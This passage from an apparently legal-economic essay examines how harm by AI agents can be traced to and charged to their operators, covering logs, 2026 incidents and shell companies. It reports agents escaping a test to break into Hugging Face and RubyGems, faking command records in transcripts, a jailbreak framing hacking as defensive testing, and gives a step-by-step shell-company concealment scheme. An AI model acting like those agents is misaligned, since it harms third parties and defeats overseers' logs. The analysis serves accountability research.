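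A presumption that nobody could challenge would also make framing more profitable, because anyone who stole a company's key could make the company liable for whatever they did with it.

A presumption that the operator can rebut avoids the worst of both problems, at least in a claim for damages against a business. To rebut it, the business would have to produce its logs, so it would have a reason to keep good ones. The rule works less well for a householder, who may not know what logs the agent keeps, or when another company holds all the agent's records. For fines and prosecutions, the authorities should have to prove that they have the right party, since they can demand records that a private victim can't.

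### Evidence that separates hijacking from intent

Whoever has the burden of proof, the outcome will depend on what evidence survives:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A key locked inside a chip | The command came from the company's own device | Who or what made the device sign it |
| A tamper-evident log | Nobody changed the entries unnoticed | Whether they were true and complete to begin with |
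| A receipt from the service that the agent contacted | What the service received | Why the agent sent it |
| A record of what the agent read and was told | Where the harmful instruction came from | Who planted it |

A *hardware-bound key* is locked inside a chip and can sign messages without ever leaving it, so a thief who copies the agent's files doesn't get the key. If Drift's tokens had worked only with such a key, the hackers would have found them much harder to use from their own computers. But malicious software on the company's device or a dishonest employee could still use the chip to sign a command.

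A log's reliability depends partly on who writes it. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) objects that commercial monitoring tools collect records from the agent's own software or its operator's systems. A hijacked agent could leave out what it did, and a guilty operator could rewrite the log. An agent's own account can also be wrong without any tampering. One agent that Shapira and colleagues studied reported deleting a secret email that was still in its owner's mailbox.

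*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets a demanding standard for such a log. For each important action, the log must record which agent acted, the action's inputs and outputs, and its place in the sequence. Nobody, including the operator, should be able to deny or change any of these without an outside checker noticing.

Figuera proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt and publish it, encrypted, in a public log. In the running example, the client's database would sign a receipt for the deletion, which the company couldn't forge or alter. However, Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason yet to issue receipts, and that a service could conspire with the operator to fake them. Only the agent's owner can decrypt the published copy, which is a problem when the owner is the suspect. A thief with a stolen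 token would also receive genuine receipts.

The most useful evidence about intent is a record of the information the agent acted on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, its tool use and how retrieved information affected its decisions, and that operators protect those logs from tampering. Investigators could then ask whether an action is explained by the user's task or by something the agent read. *AttriGuard* (2026), a proposed defence against hijacking, makes the same distinction before the agent acts.

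Suppose the log shows that the company asked its agent to summarise the morning's emails, that one email contained an instruction to delete the client's records, and that the agent deleted them. Hijacking is the natural explanation unless the instruction came from the company's own manager.

A guilty company could send itself the email. The log would then support a false story even though every entry in it was genuine. Investigators would need evidence from outside the log, such as who controlled the sending account, whether other companies received the same message, and who gained from the deletion.

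A company may have to pay even if it proves that its agent was hijacked. If the agent only needed to read the client's records but the company also let it delete them, the client could argue that the company was negligent, because planted instructions are a well-known danger. California's AB 316 bars only the argument that the AI acted autonomously, so the company could blame the hijacker, but the company could still be responsible for its own carelessness.

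A company might also claim that its agent was hijacked but have no logs to support the claim. Du and Chen's system treats missing records as a source of doubt and identifies whose records are missing, so nobody can avoid blame by destroying evidence. A court could apply the same principle to an operator that had a duty to keep logs, with an exception for one that could show the hijacker erased them.

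## How agents were traced to their operators in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each acknowledged incidents in which their AI agents went beyond what they were supposed to do, and several of these involved break-ins at other organisations. The incidents offer some evidence of how well anyone can trace an agent's harm to its operator. In these cases the company that ran the agents had also built them, so nobody had to identify a customer from a provider's records.

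| Incident | When it happened | When the operator knew | When the victim or public learned who was responsible | How the link came out | Publicly known penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agents breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic disclosed it | None known |
| OpenAI's agents flood RubyGems | May, with some activity until 18 June | Unclear | 11 September | Outside researchers traced it, then OpenAI confirmed it | None known |
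| Google's Gemini test | May | By September | September | Google confirmed it | None known |
| OpenAI's agents and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | OpenAI told the government | None known |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (public) | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | None known; a nonprofit's suit was pending in early November |

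So far, identifying the operator has been much easier than penalising it, though companies may have settled some of these cases privately, and courts are slow. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why OpenAI wasn't facing charges and compared the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the internet.

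The public learned who was behind the Hugging Face attack eight days after it ended. The delay was 84 days in the Australian government's case and about four months in RubyGems's. If the companies had deleted their records after 30 days, an investigator who started when the public found out would have had complete records only for Hugging Face.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its monitoring software flagged a break-in, and its staff used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, they identified the weaknesses the intruder had used and the credentials it had touched. They also concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack.

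Hugging Face couldn't tell whose system was behind the attack. It didn't know which model the agents ran on, or whether that model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. The company had no suspect when it reported the attack to law enforcement.

The agents used other people's accounts, so even perfect identity checks on the account holders would have led investigators only to people who had nothing to do with the attack. OpenAI later explained in a technical report that one agent had found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The agents launched the attack from a computing environment that an unrelated customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. They stored files in somebody else's account at a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1".

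While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal environment. It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July in a later timeline, which Schneier quotes. The earlier start date reflects the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. Hugging Face also had a more direct clue in its evidence, the name of an OpenAI server. It isn't clear when its staff noticed the name or understood what it meant.

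A smaller victim would probably have learned less about the attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the company from submitting the attackers' commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which many businesses aren't equipped to do.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. The connection came three days later, and OpenAI's report describes how its staff made it:

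1. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory, a server from which OpenAI's agents downloaded software. Staff linked it to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws.
2. They found that agents in an earlier run of the test had stored a file at Organization 1, which led them to the account where the agents kept stolen data and attack tools.
3. Among the files from that account were Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them.
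4. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

The credentials, the account and the server name together make a coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and announced it publicly the next day.

Luck played a large part in tracing the agents. The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack on its own systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to start looking.

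OpenAI had also traced suspicious activity to its agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, staff linked an alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages, but the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, staff discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI knew on 27 June which test the agents belonged to, so better agent identifiers would have added little at that point.

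Only OpenAI's records could show which models were responsible. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers. The records also revealed other people the agents had affected. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. An account holder whose leaked password the agents had used might never have noticed or complained.

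### What outside investigators added

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examine the incident at its offices for six days between late July and mid-August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focused on what the agents had done and why, because OpenAI had already identified itself as their operator.

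They found that about 1,200 agents had used the hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also questioned Hugging Face's inference, drawn from its own evidence, that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. A victim can rarely see that reasoning, which could matter a lot in a case that depends on intent.

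An investigation like this depends heavily on which records the operator hands over. At first, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search, including some they already had. To check for gaps, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

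This was a good check, but the copy of the message board also came from OpenAI. OpenAI agreed the investigation's questions with the researchers, but it set the dates covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They acknowledge that, while drafting and editing, they kept in mind that a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

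The researchers also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had faked the record of a command, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the examples they found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding unless the two refer to different records.

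Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

### The RubyGems attack

RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. In May, agents opened many accounts there by exploiting a flaw in its email check, then uploaded more than 2,000 packages, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l'attacco a RubyGems di maggio*. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days. Between its reopening and 18 June, the agents published another 88 packages.

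At the time, the people handling the attack assumed humans were behind it. A board member of Ruby Central, the nonprofit that runs RubyGems, called it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", as quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*.

The Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit research group, traced the RubyGems packages to OpenAI in September without access to OpenAI's logs. Its researchers had recently examined another case, in which agents turned a little-known German wiki into a message board, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* lists similarities between the two cases. The agents in both cases accessed 49 of the same files, and 1,397 of the packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Hundreds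 of packages also had "oai" in their name or author field.

The software developer Simon Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki case the most convincing evidence (Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). That seems right, since anyone who wanted to frame OpenAI could have typed "oai" into a form. But the resemblance pointed to OpenAI only because the company had admitted responsibility for the wiki agents. If an unknown operator had run both groups of agents, the researchers could have shown that the groups were probably connected, but not who ran them.

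OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet during training, and described their tasks as benign. The researchers had heard from people close to RubyGems that OpenAI never notified the service. Willison says OpenAI may have failed to find the attack in its own logs, or may have known about it and kept quiet.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is slight evidence that the company did not know about the RubyGems uploads. It describes a file that an agent wrote to Hugging Face on 26 May as "the earliest confirmed file written to an external platform", although agents had been uploading packages to RubyGems two weeks earlier. But the report concentrates on the events leading to the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could have known about the RubyGems uploads and treated them as a separate matter.

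Earlier tracing could have protected RubyGems users. On 12 May, the agents tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that RubyGems didn't discover until July, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. Ruby Central says the attempt failed, though the researchers couldn't entirely rule out a theft. If OpenAI had recognised the attack and warned RubyGems in May, RubyGems could have fixed the flaw about two months sooner.

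### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, a GitHub account called "crabby-rathbun" proposed a small change to its code. According to Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the account appeared to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw. Shambaugh rejected the change, and the agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

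The post appeared under the name MJ Rathbun, which didn't identify anyone who could answer for it. It was also unclear how much of the work a human had done. 404 Media called the author an "alleged AI agent" and noted that people had been behind much of the activity on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. An incident report, *Scott Shambaugh and the PR Rejection That Became a Reputation Attack*, notes how long an accountable owner took to appear. This suggests that someone eventually came forward, but the delay left Shambaugh with nobody to ask for a correction while people were reading the post.

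Shambaugh might have been able to identify the owner through legal action. GitHub could have had the owner's email or IP address, and if the agent used a commercial model, the model's provider could have had an account record. He would probably have needed a court order to get either, and few people would pay for one over an insulting blog post.

When the technology magazine Ars Technica covered the story, it attributed to Shambaugh several sentences he had never said. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he asked for a correction and the magazine admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. It also withdrew the article. AI had now produced damaging text about him twice, but in the magazine's case he knew whom to contact, and the publisher had a reputation to protect.

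### The cases nobody has traced

Someone identified the operator in all five incidents in the table, but this is weak evidence of how often tracing succeeds, because the table includes only incidents that someone has connected to a company. In August, it would not have included the RubyGems incident, because its operator was still unknown. A list of attacks by unknown agents would be hard to compile, since victims may mistake the agents for human spammers or hackers, or not notice the attacks at all.

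A few missing cases could change whether the company in the running example buys human checks, which it does only if more than 37.5% of the harms its agent causes are traced to it. If the five traced incidents were the only ones, the share would be 100%. Eight similar untraced incidents would lower it to 5 in 13, or about 38%, which is still just above the threshold. With nine, it would be 36%, and the company would skip the checks. Nobody knows whether the number of untraced incidents is closer to zero or to several hundred.

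An average would also hide large differences between operators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep detailed logs, employ security staff and could damage their reputations if they were caught covering up an incident. A criminal who runs an agent on a rented computer has no such reason to cooperate. A small business may want to cooperate but have no logs to search.

The incidents suggest that a large company with good records can trace serious harm to its own agents, sometimes within days, if something prompts it to look. Outsiders can occasionally do this without the company's help when the agents leave public traces and resemble those in a case the company has already admitted. The incidents give little reason to expect that a victim could find an operator who wanted to stay hidden.

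### What reporting duties and log access would change

A legal duty to report incidents would shorten the time between an operator discovering an incident and warning the victim. In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. A three-day deadline would have brought the warning forward by at least a week. It wouldn't have shortened the earlier delay, from 18 June until OpenAI learned of the incident.

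The penalty for silence would have to be large. Suppose the company in the running example discovers that its agent caused $1,000,000 of damage, and there is a one-in-four chance that someone else will trace it. Reporting costs the company $1,000,000, while staying silent costs it $250,000 on average. If the law adds a fine *F* for concealing the incident, the company does better to report it only if

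0.25 × (1,000,000 + *F*) > 1,000,000, or *F* > 3,000,000.

A smaller fine would be enough if the law let operators who reported promptly pay less, but the victim would then need compensation from another source.

Fining companies for hiding what they know also gives them a reason not to investigate. Lawmakers could address this by requiring operators to keep logs and search them for outside victims after any serious escape from a test environment. OpenAI might have started such a search on 26 May, when its agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

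Victims and operators also need somewhere to compare evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July but didn't make the connection until they discussed particular credentials on 20 July. A trusted body could collect details from both sides, such as server names and coded fingerprints of stolen credentials, and look for matches. It could then alert both companies without publishing anything that would help another attacker.

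Independent access to logs would help most when a company disputes what its agents did or gives an incomplete account. Investigators with legal powers, like those who examine air crashes, could choose which dates and systems to cover without the operator's agreement. They would also need time. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months. Copies of important logs would have to be stored where the agents couldn't alter them.

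These powers are useful only once investigators know or suspect whose logs to demand. They would not have helped Shambaugh in the days after the blog post appeared. A personhood credential for each account might have let GitHub suspend the owner, and a name held under seal might have let a court identify the owner, but either would have had to be in place before the agent posted.

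## Shell companies and operators who cannot pay

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have paid large damages for what their agents did in 2026, but many operators couldn't. A client that traces the deletion of its records to the right company might find that the company has $200,000 in the bank, or that it exists only on paper and owns nothing.

### What a small operator stands to lose

A person or company is *judgment-proof* if it has too few reachable assets to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a party treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets.

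Suppose the company in the running example has $200,000 and victims always trace it. If its agent does $1,000,000 of damage, the company loses $200,000 and the client bears the rest. The human checks cut the chance of damage from 10% to 2%, so they cut the company's expected loss from $20,000 to $4,000. That saves $16,000, but the checks cost $30,000, so the company skips them. As with an algorithmic corporation, they are worth buying only if

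0.08 × assets > 30,000, or assets > $375,000.

If victims trace only a share *q* of harms, the company needs *q* × assets to be more than $375,000. Raising the penalty to make up for poor tracing works only if the company has the money to pay the higher penalty:

| Assets | Penalty | Share traced (*q*) | What the checks save | Does the company buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 | $16,000 | No |
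| $200,000 | $4,000,000 | 1 | $16,000 | No |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 | $40,000 | Yes |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.5 | $20,000 | No |
| $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 | 0.25 | $20,000 | No |
| $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 | 0.25 | $80,000 | Yes |

Lack of money also leads companies to run agents that aren't worth running. If the agent earns $40,000 a year, the company with $200,000 can skip the checks, expect to lose $20,000 and keep the other $20,000. Its victims lose another $80,000 a year on average. A company that could pay in full wouldn't run the agent, because running it would cost $50,000.

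Negligence law does slightly better than strict liability here. A careful company owes nothing under negligence, so the checks remove its whole expected loss and are worth buying once its assets pass $300,000. Shavell found the same general pattern, but he assumed that precautions take effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care when precautions cost money. It doesn't produce more care in this example, although the strict-liability threshold falls a little, to $367,500, because victims can't collect money the company has already spent on checks.

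### How to build a principal with nothing to lose

A rich operator can make itself judgment-proof by acting through a *shell principal*, a company or nominee that answers for the agent on paper while the real controller stays hidden or out of reach. It might do so as follows:

1. The controller pays a formation agent to register a company. This takes hours or days and costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.
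2. A *nominee director* signs the documents and appears on the register, but has privately agreed to follow the controller's instructions.
3. A second company, registered in another country, owns the first. A third may own the second.
4. The first company rents computing power and signs the agent's delegation certificate. It pays its profits up the chain and keeps only enough for the month's bills.

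A shop that checked the certificate would find nothing false in it, because the company exists and its director is a real person with a genuine passport. To find out who controls the company, an investigator would need records from every registry and formation agent in the chain, and some of them might hand over records only if a foreign court ordered it.

A company can save a lot by moving its agent into a shell. For example, a company with $2,000,000 that victims can always trace spends $50,000 a year on checks and expected damages. If it moved the agent into a shell with $10,000 and skipped the checks, it would expect to lose $1,000 a year. Even if the shell cost $3,000 a year to maintain, the company would save $46,000 a year.

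Economists have often used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" as synonyms. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose distinguishing the terms. The distinction is useful here because the two problems need different remedies. Better records can help a victim find a hidden owner, but they don't help if the owner has too little money to pay. A shell company can cause both problems at once.

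People also use shell companies for lawful reasons, such as limiting their liability or keeping their affairs private. One seller openly described other uses, calling a corporation "a fall guy, a servant, a good friend or a decoy".

### Buying a company without showing a passport

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a stranger can buy an untraceable company. In 2010 and 2011, their team posed as 21 fictitious consultants and emailed nearly 3,800 firms, in more than 170 jurisdictions, that set up companies for customers. Each consultant said he wanted confidentiality, lower taxes and limited liability, and asked which identity documents he would have to supply. The researchers randomly varied details such as the consultant's nationality, so some customers looked much riskier than others.

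In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022), Findley, Gullo and colleagues report that about 61% of the 7,146 approaches got no reply. Of the replies, 22% offered a company without asking for any identification, and about a quarter asked for identification but didn't require a certified copy.

Providers in offshore financial centres were stricter than those in rich countries. On average, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 offshore providers to get an offer without an identity check, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. American providers rarely replied to the emails, but more than 40% of those that did asked for no identification.

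Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that reminding providers about international law had no significant effect overall, while offering to pay extra made them less likely to follow the rules. Allred, Findley and colleagues found in *Anonymous shell companies* that providers in tax havens did respond to such reminders.

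These results are about fifteen years old, but a second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. Of roughly 5,400 approaches, 10% led to an offer without identification, compared with 8.7% in the first round. The difference is too small to show that things got worse, especially since the researchers contacted a different set of providers. They also counted offers rather than completed companies, so some providers might have asked for a passport later. Still, having to send about ten emails to find a willing provider is not much of an obstacle.

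### What ownership registers record

A government can require companies to report their *beneficial owners*, the people who really own or control them. The US Congress did this in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which created a database at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) for law enforcement to use. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted US companies from reporting. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already filed.

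Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. In a lawsuit described in Land Line's *BOI reporting*, 20 states and the District of Columbia claim that the original law covered more than 32 million companies and that fewer than 30,000 are still covered. They also argue that a foreign company can avoid reporting by creating an American subsidiary or transferring ownership to a US citizen. Either would be a small extra step for a shell company behind an AI agent.

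Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the change as relief for "millions of law-abiding business owners", as quoted in National Law Review's *2026 Updates to Corporate Transparency Act*. Paperwork for 32 million companies is a burden, and most of them will never be involved in a crime. But the exemption covers both bakeries and companies that exist only to sign an agent's certificates.

An appeals court upheld the Corporate Transparency Act itself in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 5 October 2026. The states sued on 27 October to restore the reporting requirement and stop FinCEN from deleting the records, which they expect it to do by 10 February 2027. According to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026), as of 24 November the suit had made a court ruling on the law's future much more likely. If FinCEN deletes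 the records before any ruling for the states, the information will be lost unless companies file again.

The United Kingdom has a public register of company owners, but for years the registrar, Companies House, accepted entries without checking them. Findley and colleagues found an owner called "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven", and another called "Mr XXXXXX". Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, Companies House began requiring new directors and controlling owners to verify their identities on 18 November 2025, with a year-long transition for existing ones. Both groups can verify directly with the government or through an authorised firm, such as an accountant or a formation agent.

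Identity verification should remove Mr XXXXXX. It is less useful against a nominee, who can honestly verify his own identity while hiding whom he works for. The registrar cannot check the identity of a controlling owner who never declares herself. But investigators can at least question a nominee who has verified his identity, and he has something to lose by lying.

### Companies with no human in charge

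Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that a company might not need a human behind it at all. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US business form whose owners are called members:

1. A person sets up an LLC as its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
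3. She transfers money and other property to the company.
4. She resigns, leaving a company with no members and a program in control.

Under the uniform act that many states base their LLC laws on, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. He also suggested that two LLCs could own each other, so that each always had a member.

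In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki acknowledged that his proposed ban on companies controlled by programs would be very hard to enforce. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones the ban covers. A company can also move its registration to another state or country, and governments that earn registration fees have a reason to welcome it. LoPucki worried that a program with its own company could trade and build up wealth without anyone realising it wasn't a person.

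Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that LLC laws don't support Bayern's reading. Legislators wrote them for businesses with human owners, and a court could refuse to treat a gap in the wording as permission for a company with no human owners. A court seems likely to refuse if a case reaches it. But such a company can operate for years before anyone challenges it, and a shop that accepts its payments has little reason to ask who owns it.

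A more practical reply is that few people would want to use Bayern's method, because the founder gives up both the money and her control. An operator who wants to avoid liability can instead use a nominee and keep the profits. The founder might still be liable for setting up a dangerous company, although her resignation could make her harder to find. At present, then, the method adds little to the problem of ordinary shells. It would matter more if agents could set up companies without a human founder.

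In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) expects some people to give up ownership deliberately. His example is a program that prepares tax returns. If nobody can trace its owner, its income may go untaxed, and it can undercut competitors that pay tax. Fagan would give ownership of an untraceable program in the cloud to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody of it. If a program isn't worth the effort of taking custody, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

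This could bring a profitable program back under someone's control. It is less likely to work after a disaster, because nobody would volunteer to own an agent that came with a $1,000,000 debt. If the new owner didn't take on the debt, the client would still get nothing, but a bounty could at least pay someone to stop the agent.

### GTG-1002, a principal beyond legal reach

An operator can also be rich and known but beyond the reach of the courts. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. In a November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002.

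The hackers told Claude it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Those people chose the targets, so the agent did not surprise its operators.

Anthropic could connect the attacks to particular accounts and believed it knew who was behind them, but it didn't publish the technical evidence outsiders would need to check this. Even with perfect evidence, a victim would have had little chance of collecting damages. US law protects foreign governments from lawsuits, with limited exceptions. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by an American who said Ethiopia had infected his home computer in Maryland with spyware. One exception covers some wrongs committed in the United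 States, but the court held that it didn't apply when part of the wrong took place abroad.

Prosecutors also struggle to bring foreign government hackers to trial. In 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and a decade later it had not brought any of them to trial. Stricter identity checks might not have kept GTG-1002 out either, since a government can give its hackers genuine passports in false names.

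Anthropic banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and gave information to the authorities. Those steps could interrupt the campaign without holding anyone responsible for it. For a state with money and patience, the main consequence was probably having to find another way to gain access.

### Reaching the people behind the company

Courts are cautious about piercing the veil to make a company's owners pay, as the New York taxi case showed. Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) examined about 1,600 reported US cases and found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them. The rate was about 31% in tort cases, which include claims by people who never chose to deal with the company.

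Even a 31% chance of being held liable could make an owner careful. Suppose a rich parent company runs the agent through a subsidiary with $200,000, and victims always trace the subsidiary. If a court would make the parent pay the full $1,000,000 31% of the time, the group would pay an average of $448,000 per accident. That is above the $375,000 threshold, so the group would buy the checks. If victims could identify the parent only half the time, the average would fall to $324,000 and the group would skip the checks. Thompson's 31% figure comes from cases that ended in a reported decision, so the chance for an ordinary claim could be quite different.

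If courts pierced the corporate veil more often, investors would risk their savings on businesses they don't manage. Some owners could still avoid paying, either because they hide behind a nominee or because they have as little money as the company.

Criminal liability can deter a controller who has no money, because a court can imprison her. Shavell points out that imprisonment is expensive for society, so it makes sense mainly where fines and damages fail. Criminal liability also requires stronger proof than civil liability. A prosecutor would have to show that she controlled the company, and usually that she knew about the danger or ignored it. She may still escape punishment by staying abroad or by leaving a nominee to take the blame.

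### Money set aside in advance

A government could require a company to have enough money to pay for an accident before it runs a high-risk agent. In the running example, a minimum of just over $375,000 would lead the company to buy the checks, and a minimum of $1,000,000 would also let it compensate the client in full.

A minimum asset requirement shuts out small operators whose agents do more good than harm. Suppose an agent earns $60,000 a year, costs $30,000 to check and causes $20,000 of expected harm. Its net gain is $10,000, but a company with $200,000 couldn't run it if the minimum were higher. Dishonest operators could also get around the requirement by borrowing the money for the day of the inspection.

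A *bond* makes that trick harder because a third party holds the money or promises to pay. If the company has to lock up $375,000 that could have earned 6% elsewhere, the bond costs it $22,500 a year. It could instead pay a bonding company to take on the obligation, but the bonding company would need to judge how risky the agent was, much as an insurer does.

Compulsory insurance lets a company pay for the expected harm without owning enough to cover the worst case. Few judgment-proof companies would buy full cover voluntarily. If the company with $200,000 bought it, four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the client.

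*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe a company's precautions and to weaken it when they can't. If victims always trace the company responsible, an uninsured company with $500,000 buys the checks because they save it $40,000. If it has to buy full cover at a premium that is the same with or without the checks, they save it nothing and it stops buying them. An insurer could leave the company to pay part of each loss, but the checks would be worth buying only if that part were more than $375,000, which the company with $200,000 couldn't pay.

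Insurers might be able to watch an agent's operator more closely than they watch a driver. A tamper-evident log could show that an employee approved each risky command, but not whether she had read the command first.

Some operators will not buy insurance. Most US states require car insurance, but the Insurance Research Council estimated that about one driver in seven had none in 2022. Banks and cloud companies could refuse to serve an agent without proof of insurance, but an operator could look for services abroad that don't require it. A public fund, like those that some states have set up for people hit by uninsured drivers, could compensate the client in such cases. Careful operators would have to pay for careless ones through taxes or levies, and the careless ones would have no added reason to buy the checks.

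### Liability for whoever vouched for the shell

Another option is to extend liability to the firm that helped the shell look respectable, such as a formation agent, an identity-checking company or the issuer of the AI agent's certificate. Shavell notes that extending liability to others can reduce risk if they have assets and some control over the person who causes the harm. A formation agent has that control only when it decides whether to accept the customer.

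Making a formation agent pay for every loss that the shell company couldn't cover would probably go too far. If the company in the running example had no money and skipped the checks, its formation agent would face an expected $100,000 a year in damages after charging perhaps $1,000. Few formation agents would accept any customer who planned to run AI agents, so honest small businesses would lose access to their services too.

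A fine for failing to make a proper check is more realistic, but it has to be large. Suppose a customer offers a formation agent an extra $1,000 to avoid showing a passport, and the authorities have a 1% chance of finding out. Only a fine above $100,000 would make the offer unattractive. Many formation agents are small firms that couldn't pay that much, so governments would have to demand a bond from them as well, or take away their licence.

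A customer can avoid a formation agent's checks by filing the papers herself, which US states allow, or by using a formation agent in a country that doesn't enforce the rules. She can also send a nominee with a genuine passport. The formation agent might then make every check the law requires and still register a company whose real controller it has never met.

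## Agents that hire or create other agents

A controller who wants to stay hidden can put several companies between herself and her AI agent, and several agents between herself and the harm. Agents are much cheaper to create than companies. A long chain of agents can leave investigators unable to tell who was responsible, even when nobody is trying to hide.

In the home-network story by Arbel and colleagues, a householder lets an AI assistant, Claude, speed up the internet connection and later hears from the FBI about the use of a defence contractor's network. Claude and its seventeen copies work with a service that runs on another company's model, GPT-7, and with small open-source Qwen agents, which consult a network-mapping service called MeshBoost. An Alexa device coordinates the work and offers the householder the technical details, but the householder declines to read them.

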